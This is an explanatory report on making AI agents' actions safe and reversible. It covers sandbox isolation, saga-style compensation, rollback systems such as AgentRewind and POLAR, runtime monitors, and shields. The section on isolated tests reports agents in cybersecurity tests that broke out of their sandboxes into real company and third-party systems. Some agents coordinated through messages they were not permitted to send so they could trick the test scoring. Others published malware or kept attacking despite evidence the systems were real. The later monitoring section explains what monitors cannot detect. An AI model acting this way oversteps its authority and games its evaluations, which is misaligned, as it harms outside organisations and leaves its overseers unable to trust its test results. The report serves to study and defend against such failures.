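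The 0% harm rate excludes cases where the agent's original action was already a mistake. With those cases included, the rate was 7%. In AppWorld, which tested only the decision rule, AMV-Guard completed fewer tasks than an agent that never checked.

The gate also cannot check a fact that it fails to list. When Wang and colleagues tested it on kinds of data it had not seen, the share of cases with harm rose to 15.2%. The PocketOS agent's mistake depended partly on what its token was allowed to do, and a gate could have checked this only if it had first listed it as an assumption.

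### When isolated tests reach real systems

Developers need to let agents explore during training and testing, including in ways they would never permit elsewhere. They often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, so the test environment must be isolated well enough to prevent any harm. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that this isolation had failed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, agents in cybersecurity tests compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

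METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR staff members and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 joined the attack. Most often, they were trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. The investigators did not examine the full extent of the damage or whether OpenAI's fixes would work, so only the company's account is available on those points.

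The messages also weaken the tests as evidence. A developer who runs 1,200 separate trials expects the results to be independent, but agents that share discoveries can all fail together.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. It introduced stronger isolation and tighter limits on internet access. It also began to require automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing.

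After OpenAI first disclosed the incident on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, including a database with several hundred rows of live data at one of them. In another incident, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case that its first search had missed.

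Anthropic first said that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It later withdrew that explanation as too strong because it relied on what the models had written about their beliefs. Anthropic's fuller assessment is that the models played down evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. When researchers replayed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

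Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed and that the task can be solved. Prompts should now include the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of a claim that the model has no access, because the instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open.

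### When a trial counts as evidence

For a trial to support a claim about safety, the copy must behave like the real system in every respect that the specification mentions. Let L(s) be the facts in state s that matter to the specification, such as which orders exist. Engineers would have to pair each real state s with a state c of the copy and prove two things about every pair:

- L(s) = L(c), so the specification cannot distinguish the two states.
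- If an action can take the real system from s to s′, the same action can take the copy from c to some state c′ that is paired with s′.

By induction, every possible real trace has a counterpart in the copy that matches it in every respect relevant to the specification. So if no trace in the copy violates the specification, no real trace does either. A single successful trial proves this only if the action has just one possible outcome.

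In the subscription example, the copy passes this test for the rule "no order is lost" as long as it includes everything that affects orders. It fails for "no paid subscription ends" because it contains no subscriptions, so the first condition doesn't hold even before the agent acts. Engineers can often find such gaps by checking that the copy represents everything the specification mentions, but this won't help if the specification leaves out subscriptions.

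An approximate copy gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose that at each step, the copy's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true one. Then over n steps, the chance of breaking the specification differs between the copy and the real system by at most n × ε. Like the union bound, this bound becomes useless in a long run unless ε is tiny. Measuring ε for a company's computers would be difficult, particularly for rare events.

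The copy must also match the real system when the agent acts, and a copy made from last night's data may be out of date. Caper avoids this problem for local files by keeping the result of the trial run, so the command doesn't have to run again under different conditions.

Testing a whole run is harder than testing one command, because the agent may behave differently if it notices that it is in a copy. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. It can't assume that the newer models would avoid such actions on real systems, because Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation.

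## Can an agent's mistakes be undone?

In the subscription example, a deletion worked on a copy but ended several hundred paid subscriptions when the agent repeated it on the live system. The company could try to recover in three ways. It could restore a *checkpoint*, a saved earlier state, such as last night's customer table. It could take *compensating actions*, new actions that offset the old ones without erasing them, such as starting new subscriptions and refunding the days customers lost. Or it could *repair forward*, accepting the changed state and working towards the original goal from there, for example by leaving the duplicates deleted and fixing only the affected accounts.

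The checkpoint doesn't include the payment company's records. That company may accept new subscriptions, but some customers will already have read a cancellation notice. Forward repair needs no saved state, but the agent has to work out everything that went wrong.

### Transactions and sagas

Databases protect short jobs with *transactions*, which are groups of operations that take effect together or not at all. Until a transaction *commits*, which makes its changes final, the database can cancel the whole group, and it normally hides the unfinished changes from other users. This works for a few seconds inside one database, but not for booking a trip, because an airline won't keep a seat locked for an hour while an agent compares hotels.

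In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* for long jobs of this kind. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to language-model agents. A saga splits the job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ that each commit at once, and pairs every step Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system compensates the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, (Tⱼ fails), Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁.

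Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel for a conference, then finds that the conference is full.

| Step | Action | Result | Net amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Book the flight | Airline charges $400 | $400 |
| T₂ | Book the hotel | Hotel charges $300 | $700 |
| T₃ | Register for the conference | Fails | $700 |
| C₂ | Cancel the hotel | Hotel refunds $270 | $430 |
| C₁ | Cancel the flight | Airline refunds $320 | $110 |

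The order in which an agent undoes steps matters when one step depends on another. If the hotel gave a discount to passengers of that airline, cancelling the flight first might void the discount and change what the hotel refunds.

The traveller has lost $110, although Chang and Geng describe the outcome of a failed saga as a return to the original state. A saga's steps are also visible to others before the whole job has succeeded, so a colleague may have read the hotel confirmation and booked a room there too, or the hotel may have turned someone away while the agent held the last room. A failed saga therefore leads to an acceptable state instead of the original one, and someone has to decide in advance what is acceptable.

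The order of the steps can reduce the damage. If the agent had tried to register first, it would have had nothing to cancel. A step with no compensation, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, should come after every step that might fail, if possible.

Compensations can fail as well. If the airline's website is down when the agent tries to cancel, the saga is stuck halfway, and the software has to keep trying. Retrying is safe only if a second cancellation request has no further effect and the record of completed steps survives a crash.

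### Sagas for language-model agents

A language model adds another problem, because it may forget what it has booked. In Chang and Geng's example, a flight is later cancelled but the hotel booking stays active because nothing connects the two. SagaLLM keeps a record outside the model's context of the bookings, every operation with its compensation, and which operations depend on which. When something fails, the system uses these dependencies to compensate only the operations affected. Separate agents, each given a short and specific context, check the work.

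Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems such as coordinating a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, and report that it kept to constraints and adapted to disruptions better than language models working alone. They attribute models' difficulty in checking their own work to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Those theorems concern what a formal system can prove, and don't imply that a model can't find errors in its own plan, such as a double booking.

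In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test of SagaLLM by adapting its register of compensations for τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Across six models and three domains, the register raised the average score in seven of the 18 combinations and lowered it in 11. They warn that their version is not a validated reproduction, so the result is only weak evidence against SagaLLM.

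Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS, a 2025 system whose agents repair faults in cloud services. It treats each attempted repair as a transaction, saving a checkpoint and putting each action the agents take on a stack. If a score of the fault's severity shows that the repair has made things worse, an "Undo Agent" reverses the actions, starting with the latest. This property is called *transactional non-regression*. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a mapping study of reliability research, cites it in recommending that agent software enforce properties that allow rollback.

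The protection depends on an accurate severity score. If an agent deleted a queue of unprocessed orders, the number of errors might fall, and the system would then keep the change. Each action on the stack also needs a working inverse.

### Rewinding the agent and its files

Compensation and undo stacks change the outside environment. But an agent also has a *context*, the text its model has read and written so far, and after a mistake this contains failed attempts and false conclusions. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores both together. Before each decision the model makes, it saves the context and the files in the agent's workspace. If the agent concludes it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it learned. AgentRewind then restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note.

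Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements. After every submission, the benchmark reports the first unmet requirement to the agent. A run ends if the agent fails the same requirement five times in a row. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version, using GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
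|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

An agent that rewound its context but not its files did worse than one that never rewound. Its rewound context described the files as they were before its later actions changed them. Rewinding without the note was also worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

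In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and make a catalogue that included six deliberately broken test files. An agent that couldn't rewind ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. It tried to fix this by creating new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. Another agent restarted from scratch 26 times, losing its repairs to the library each time, and never met all the requirements. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake as the first, returned to the point just before it ran the program, and finished the task.

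Zhuang and colleagues also gave each of 50 failed runs a second chance from exactly the same state. Agents that continued from there succeeded in 8% of cases, while agents that could rewind succeeded in 30%. Both groups knew they had failed repeatedly, so even an agent that knows about a mistake often can't repair it.

The main benchmark's tasks suit the method because they are built around ordinary operations that the tools cannot undo, such as rewriting a project's history. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also restores only files, so it cannot reverse a payment made after the checkpoint.

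*Rollback-Induced Reflection* (RIR), described by Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, is more selective about what the agent remembers. Suppose an agent picks up a key, gets stuck and returns to a point before it had the key. It should remember where it found the key, but it no longer has it. RIR restores the environment and the context but keeps a separate memory, which holds the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. The memory leaves out the agent's current situation because the checkpoint supplies it.

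In RIR, the agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer that uses the same language model decides whether to roll back or continue. The reviewer also checks the run every four to eight steps, and more often when the run seems to be going badly. If it decides on a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the cause of the failure, to lose as little work as possible.

Yu and colleagues compared methods on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. These are some of the average success rates:

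| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| GA-Rollback, an earlier rollback method | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own work | 34.2% | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| RIR | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

RIR beat the best competing method by 3 to 6.6 percentage points. GA-Rollback did worse than using no recovery method with two of the three models. On the science tasks, it rolled back about three times per task, while RIR rolled back about once. Each rollback uses up some of the agent's limited steps. RIR's success rate on those tasks with DeepSeek-V3 was 76.8%. It fell to 69.4% when the agent rolled back without keeping its lessons, and to 70.5% when it kept its lessons without rolling back.

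An agent can store a lesson and still not follow it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding that agents usually violated a user's earlier correction even when they had recalled it.

### Working out the undo before acting

POLAR looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it, rather than after something has gone wrong like the systems above, and blocks the action if it finds none. It uses a table, written by hand for each domain, that lists which tool can undo which. For each proposed call, it checks the table against the current database and assembles a sequence of undo steps. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation scores lower the greater its loss, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, a compensation with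 a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 10% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. With a loss of 20%, it would score 0.72 and POLAR would block the call.

Kang and colleagues ran POLAR on τ²-bench, with 150 attempts for each combination of model and domain. It raised the average score in eight of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the retail tasks, most models scored lower, one of them by 0.24. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, even though the customer may have asked for them.

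The airline gains probably didn't come from the undo sequences. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed every entry in the airline table that could supply an undo step, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether POLAR made the agents safer.

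POLAR also never carries out its undo sequences, and Kang and colleagues say that having a sequence doesn't prove recovery will work. If the table omits an irreversible effect, such as an email that goes out with every booking, POLAR may approve the booking as reversible. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes running the compensations beforehand in an isolated virtual machine, with many automatically generated inputs. This would catch a compensation that doesn't work, but as with any trial on a copy, the real system may behave differently.

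### How recovery can cause new damage

Many agent products can rewind a conversation, but this has no effect on outside services. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. The software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no memory of having paid and pays again.

Banks' standard defence against repeated requests is to have the sender attach a unique reference number and to ignore a second request with the same number. This makes the request *idempotent*: sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. An ordinary program reuses the number when it retries, but a restored language model writes the request afresh, often with a new number, and the bank then treats it as a new payment. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't reliably prevent this, because tiny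 rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

Zheng and colleagues tested checkpoint restores with a coding agent and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten runs that didn't. They also collected reports of problems in 12 widely used agent frameworks, including resent emails and repeated charges, and found that none of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call happens exactly once.

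A lost reply can cause the same problem without any rollback. If the agent sends a payment and hears nothing back, it can't tell whether the payment went through. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) used a protocol checker to find such cases. In one draft protocol, the server records the spending before it replies, so if the reply is lost and the client retries without a stable reference, the server can count the same request twice. In another, the rules for ordinary web requests require a reference number, but the version for MCP tools leaves it optional. The proposed repair makes the number mandatory and stores it with the result, so a retry returns the earlier result.

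For this to work after a rollback, ordinary software should create the number and keep it outside the checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible calls that survives restoration. A language model would compare each new call with the log. If the amount and recipient match, the agent would receive the old reply and no money would move. If they differ, the agent would have to declare that it is deliberately doing something new. They have not yet tested this design, and if a user wants to pay Bob $500 twice, the second payment would match the first and not go through.

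Restoring old data can also erase other people's later work, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's file trials. Zheng and colleagues list a complaint that the undo button in Cursor reverted the work of unrelated agents. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) reduces this risk by recording which actions depend on which and rolling back only those that depend on the failure. It also locks shared resources so that two agents can't change them at once. But a lock only stops programs that check for it, so a colleague who edits the database directly may bypass it.

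These systems differ in what they restore:

| System | Agent's context | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Keeps important facts in a separate record | Offsets completed steps with compensating actions |
| STRATUS | Outside the undo mechanism | Reverses actions on the cloud system |
| AgentRewind | Restores it and adds a note | Restores workspace files |
| RIR | Restores it and keeps structured lessons | Restores the simulated environment or workspace files |
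| POLAR | Restores nothing | Restores nothing, but checks for an undo sequence first |
| Conversation rewind | Restores it | Leaves outside services unchanged |

Such systems are still rare in research. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions and found a rollback mechanism in 27, or about 6%. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after the agent's stored information had been corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey is not exhaustive, but they searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so the low share is unlikely to result from searching in the wrong places. The 27 works include mechanisms that correct an agent's own memory, offset the completed steps of a half-finished job, or reverse an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues believe that the ability to reverse outside effects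 is rarer still.

### Conditions for guaranteed recovery

To guarantee that an agent's action can be undone, engineers would have to establish five things:

1. Before the action, the software saved everything the action would change, in a place the action can't reach.
2. Someone notices the mistake and completes the restoration before the saved copy expires.
3. Repeating any request during recovery has no further effect.
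4. The restoration preserves changes that others have made since.
5. Nothing irreversible has left the system, such as a password or a message that someone has read.

If all five conditions hold, the restoration returns whatever the agent changed to its earlier value and leaves everything else alone, even if the recovery program crashes and restarts. PocketOS failed the first condition because its backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) includes saving the state before any destructive action as one of four principles for agent software. A company can meet the first and third conditions through ordinary engineering, but it can meet the fourth only in part, because some edits conflict.

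To meet the fifth condition, the company has to control what leaves the system. For example, it could hold outgoing emails for an hour and discard them if it rolls back the agent's work, but this delay would make a live conversation with a customer impossible.

The guarantee can also be probabilistic. By the union bound, the chance that recovery fails is at most the sum of the chances that each condition fails. If there is a 10% chance of discovering the mistake too late and each of the other four conditions has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that recovery fails is at most 14%. Saving the earlier state more reliably would lower that bound by at most one percentage point.

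### Do agents notice their own mistakes?

An agent that could reliably detect its own mistakes would discover most of them in time to undo them. The evidence for this is indirect, because the recovery experiments measure how many tasks agents complete, not what share of their mistakes they notice.

Yu and colleagues come closest. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, agents without any recovery method succeeded 67.9% of the time. With reviews only at the agent's request, the rate was 73.4%, and adding scheduled reviews raised it to 76.8%. So agents recognised some of their problems and apparently missed others. They also raised many false, or at least early, alarms. They asked for a review 3.7 times per task, and fewer than a quarter of these requests led to a rollback.

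When Yu and colleagues combined reviews that the agent requested with reviews at fixed intervals, success fell to 69%, lower than with either kind of review alone. The timing of a review seems to matter, but some of the differences between these results may be due to chance.

Asking a model to look for faults in its own work is not enough. Self-Refine does this, and with all three models it did worse on average than using no recovery method. A model that criticises correct work may replace it with something wrong. In the AgentRewind experiments, the agent learned from the benchmark which requirement it had failed, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on such outside checks to detect stalled runs.

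Most of these mistakes are relatively easy to notice because they also stop the agent from finishing its task. A harmful action, however, may look like success. The agent that deleted the duplicate customers would see a smaller table and passing tests, and might not learn about the subscriptions until customers complained.

If a mistake also disappears from the agent's context, the agent is even less likely to notice it. After the second payment to Bob, the restored agent's context contains only one payment, while the bank's records show two ordinary transfers with different reference numbers. To find the duplicate, someone has to compare those records with the user's original request.

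## What can a runtime monitor detect or prevent in principle?

Of the ways to catch mistakes that an agent misses, *runtime verification* has the most developed theory. Engineers write a specification, and a compiler turns it into a small machine that reads the agent's trace one event at a time. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) contrasts this with model checking, which examines every possible run of a system and therefore needs a complete model of it. Runtime verification examines only the run in progress, so it works even on a system that nobody can model, such as an agent built on a language model, but it gives no assurance about other runs.

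### From a rule to a machine

Take the rule "after reading a secret file, send nothing over the network". In *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a widely used language for such rules, it becomes

G(read → G ¬send).

Here *read* and *send* are statements that are true or false at each step, → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". G φ means φ holds now and at every later step. LTL has three other common operators: X φ (φ holds at the next step), F φ (φ holds now or at some later step) and φ U ψ (ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step until then).

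The compiled machine has three states, and each event moves it according to a table:

| Current state | Agent reads a secret file | Agent sends something | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Tainted | Clean | Clean |
| Tainted | Tainted | Violated | Tainted |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here is the machine's response to a short trace:

| Step | Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
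|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files in a folder | Clean | Not yet known |
| 2 | Send a status update | Clean | Not yet known |
| 3 | Read a password file | Tainted | Not yet known |
| 4 | Edit a program | Tainted | Not yet known |
| 5 | Send a status update | Violated | False |

The agent sends the same kind of message at steps 2 and 5, but only the one at step 5 breaks the rule. A monitor that looked at each command alone could not tell them apart.

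Because a finite trace is only the beginning of a run, Bauer and colleagues define three verdicts: true if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and not yet known otherwise. The verdict on the secret-file rule can never become true, since the agent could always read a secret later and then send something. For the rule ¬delete U backup, or "delete nothing until you have made a backup", the verdict is not yet known until the agent deletes something or makes a backup. It becomes false if the agent deletes something first. If the agent makes a backup first, it becomes true and the monitor can stop.

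To build the machine, the compiler makes one automaton for the runs that satisfy the formula and another for the runs that violate it. After each event, the monitor checks which of the two could still accept some continuation of the run. If both could, the verdict is not yet known. The monitor therefore reaches a verdict at the first event that makes it certain. In the worst case, the size of the machine grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2^(2ⁿ) for a formula of length n. But short rules like these need only a few states, and the monitor can construct states during the run instead of storing them all in advance.

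### Safety, liveness and deadlines

The secret-file rule is a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens. Every run that violates a safety property does so after a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo the violation. In the trace above, the violation happens at step 5.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Any finite trace, however bad it looks, has some continuation that satisfies it. Suppose the database agent makes temporary copies of the customer table and has to delete each copy eventually:

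G(copy → F delete).

Suppose an agent must eventually delete every copy it makes. No finite trace can show that the agent has broken this rule, because it might still delete even a month-old copy at the next step. No finite trace can show that the rule holds either, because the agent could make another copy and keep it. A monitor for this rule would therefore return "not yet known" forever. Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" if no later events can lead to a verdict, which for this rule is true even of the empty trace.

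Many rules combine safety and liveness. The rule ¬delete U backup forbids deletions before the first backup, which is a safety property, and requires the agent to make a backup eventually, which is a liveness property. Every property of individual runs can be split into a safety part and a liveness part, a theorem that Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, credit to Alpern and Schneider.

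Adding a deadline turns the rule about temporary copies into a safety property. If the agent must delete each copy within ten steps, the formula is

G(copy → (X delete ∨ XX delete ∨ … ∨ X¹⁰ delete)),

where ∨ means "or" and X¹⁰ means "ten steps from now". Once ten steps have passed without a deletion, the agent has broken the rule, whatever it does next. Someone has to choose the number. A short deadline will raise alarms about agents that were going to delete the copy anyway, and a long one leaves customer data exposed for longer.

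### What a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches each step just before it happens and its only power is to halt the program. He proved that it can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- The monitor sees one run, so the rule must judge each run separately.
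- It can't see the future. If the next step would make the trace unacceptable, the monitor has to halt the program even if the program was about to put things right, because the run might end before it does.
- If the monitor is ever going to reject a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Schneider's own example was a two-state version of the machine above, which halts the program when the program tries to send a message after reading a file.

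But halting can't enforce every safety property. If the agent must delete a temporary copy within ten steps, the monitor can enforce the rule by halting the agent before the tenth step. If the deadline is ten minutes, halting doesn't help, because time keeps passing and the copy is still there. Even the ten-step rule protects the customers poorly, because a halted agent obeys it without deleting the copy.

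*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made the exception precise by separating events that a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Halting works only if every violation happens at an event the monitor can prevent. A monitor can enforce "No login for three time units after a failed attempt" by blocking the login, but it cannot enforce "Deliver within three time units of a request", because that violation happens when the clock ticks. For rules that a finite machine can recognise, a program can decide whether a rule is enforceable and, if so, build the monitor, but the decision problem is PSPACE-complete, so this may be very slow for complicated rules. For context-free languages, a richer class, no program can decide the question in every case.

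A monitor for an agent would more often block a single call than end the run, so its state machine needs a rule for which events change its state. If the monitor blocks the message at step 5 but records the attempt as a send, the machine enters the Violated state and stays there. A monitor that blocks everything in that state will also reject harmless edits. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) recommends keeping attempts in the audit log but basing each decision on completed effects and the action awaiting approval. In the example, the machine would stay in the Tainted state and the agent could continue editing.

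### Holding actions back

A monitor can do more if it can also suppress the agent's actions or insert its own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) calls such a monitor an *edit automaton*. The paper requires it to be *sound*, meaning that whatever takes effect obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it doesn't change a run that already obeys the rule.

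Suppose an accounting agent must record every payment it makes. A run that stops just after a payment breaks this rule, but the same run with a record added obeys it. A halting monitor must allow or block the payment before the agent writes the record. If it allows the payment, the agent may crash before recording it. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks runs that would have been correct. An edit automaton can hold the payment back and return a message that the payment succeeded. It releases both actions when the agent writes the record, and if the agent never writes it, the payment is not made. Database transactions use the same idea.

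This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can safely release the actions it has held back. They prove that an edit automaton can enforce every renewal property, provided that a program can check whether a finite run satisfies the property and that doing nothing satisfies it. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

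The rule that the agent must eventually delete every temporary copy isn't one of them. Suppose the agent always makes a new copy before deleting the previous one. It eventually deletes every copy, but once it has made the first, at least one always exists. The monitor would therefore hold actions back forever, even though the run obeys the rule.

A monitor also can't hold back an action if the agent needs its real result. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and expects a reply. The monitor can't pretend to send the email, wait for a genuine reply and then decide whether to send it. The same problem would arise if the accounting agent needed a confirmation number from the bank. Many tool calls return information that the agent uses in its next step, so a monitor that held them back would often have to make up the output, with all the weaknesses of an emulated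 tool. A monitor may also lack the credentials it needs to insert an action. If it has them, it could meet the ten-minute deadline by deleting the temporary copy itself.

### When blocking the last step is too late

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a car heading for a cliff. A monitor that intervenes only when the next step would take the car over the edge can't prevent the fall, because the car can no longer stop in time. The monitor has to slow the car down much earlier, and determining when requires a model of how cars brake.

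A *shield* uses a model to work out in advance from which states the agent can still avoid harm, and forbids any action that might take the agent out of those states. The calculation assumes that every action has the worst outcome the model permits. For example, suppose a database upgrade may corrupt the data. Once the agent has scheduled the upgrade, it cannot be cancelled, and nobody can make a backup until it finishes.

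| State | Actions and their possible next states |
|---|---|
| 1. Backup exists | Wait → 1; delete the backup → 2 |
| 2. No backup | Make a backup → 1; schedule the upgrade → 3 |
| 3. Upgrade scheduled, no backup | Wait → 4 |
| 4. Upgrade running, no backup | Wait → 2 or 5 |
| 5. Data lost | None |

Start with W₀, the set of all states except the disaster. Then repeatedly remove any state in which every action might lead outside the set:

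Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action in s has all its possible next states in Wₖ}.

- W₀ = {1, 2, 3, 4}.
- W₁ = {1, 2, 3}. State 4 drops out because its only action may lead to state 5.
- W₂ = {1, 2}. State 3 drops out because its only action leads to state 4.
- W₃ = {1, 2}. Nothing changes, so the calculation stops.

The final set W is a *fixed point*, meaning that another round would not change it. The shield allows an action only if all its possible next states are in W. In state 2, it blocks the agent from scheduling the upgrade, two steps before any data could be lost. A monitor that blocked only actions leading directly to state 5 would let the agent schedule it. By state 4, blocking actions would no longer help, because the upgrade continues even if the monitor halts the agent. In state 1, the shield lets the agent delete the backup because the agent can still make another.

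The agent starts in W, every state in W has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads only to states in W. By induction, the agent never reaches the disaster, no matter how long it runs. Most guarantees that limit the risk at each step fail over a long task because the risk adds up, but this one does not. The shield also restricts the agent as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking that action would create a chance of violation that the agent could not later remove.

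In one worked example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry. Once the inflow valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, during which up to six litres could flow in and none might flow out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Even for this simple tank, calculating the shield involves a game with 602 states.

A shield can act before the agent, giving it a list of allowed actions, or after the agent, replacing a forbidden action with a safe one. The second arrangement works without any change to the agent, but it requires a safe action to substitute, and finding one for a software agent is a separate problem.

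The shield's guarantee holds only if the model includes every outcome that can really happen. The model may be coarse, and it may also include outcomes that can't happen. Suppose the disk in the example might fail at any time. Every action in state 2 could then lead to state 5, so the calculation would remove state 2 and the shield would forbid deleting the backup. If the engineers forget to model disk failures, the shield will allow the deletion and the proof will still look valid. A model of PocketOS's systems that listed only the token's known use would also have left out possible outcomes.

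A worst-case calculation may also rule out every action. If every action carries some small chance of disaster, W is empty. Two papers work with probabilities instead. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) concerns guarantees that hold with a stated probability, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines probabilistic shields with a learned model. A probabilistic shield has to limit the risk over the whole run, since small risks at each step add up.

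### Limits that are theorems

A monitor can't distinguish two situations that look the same to it. According to Ferrando, an exact monitor for a rule exists if and only if any two traces that produce the same observations also require the same answer. Suppose the monitor sees only the command `./backup.sh`. In one project the script copies files to a local disk, and in another it uploads them to a public server. No monitor that sees only the command can be right about both. It can block both, which is safe but stops a harmless backup, or allow both. More computing power or a better language model wouldn't help if the monitor received the same information. A second monitor on the network connection would help because it would see the upload. The theorem therefore limits what a monitor can do with a given set of observations, and engineers can often provide better ones.

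For some rules, even a monitor that sees the whole run cannot tell whether the agent broke them, because the answer depends on what the agent would have done in other runs. Suppose an agent reads a secret digit, either 0 or 1, and then posts a 0 on a public website. If it would have posted 0 whatever the secret was, it has revealed nothing, but if it posts whichever digit it reads, it has revealed the secret. When the secret is 0, the two cases produce identical traces and differ only in what the agent would have posted if the secret had been 1.

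Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on a whole set of runs *hyperproperties*. One example is noninterference, which requires that removing all secret inputs change nothing an outsider can observe. Another is a limit on the average response time over all runs, since one slow response may be acceptable if the others are fast enough. Schneider's result shows that a monitor watching single runs cannot enforce such a rule exactly. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "after reading a secret file, send nothing". This prevents leaks over the network after a read, but also blocks innocent messages. An agent that opened a configuration file containing a password could no longer report that it had finished its work.

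Ferrando's condition also applies to rules about intention. Suppose an agent may delete records to help a customer but not to hide its own errors. Two agents could delete the same record for these different reasons and leave the same trace, so no exact monitor for this rule can work from the trace alone. If the monitor also had the model's written reasoning, it could distinguish some of these cases, but only as far as that reasoning is honest and accurate. Ferrando warns that a model's claim that someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval. Engineers can replace the rule with one about facts, such as allowing the agent to delete only the records listed in a request that an employee has approved. An agent with bad intentions could still do harm by deleting records on that list.

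### Limits that are engineering

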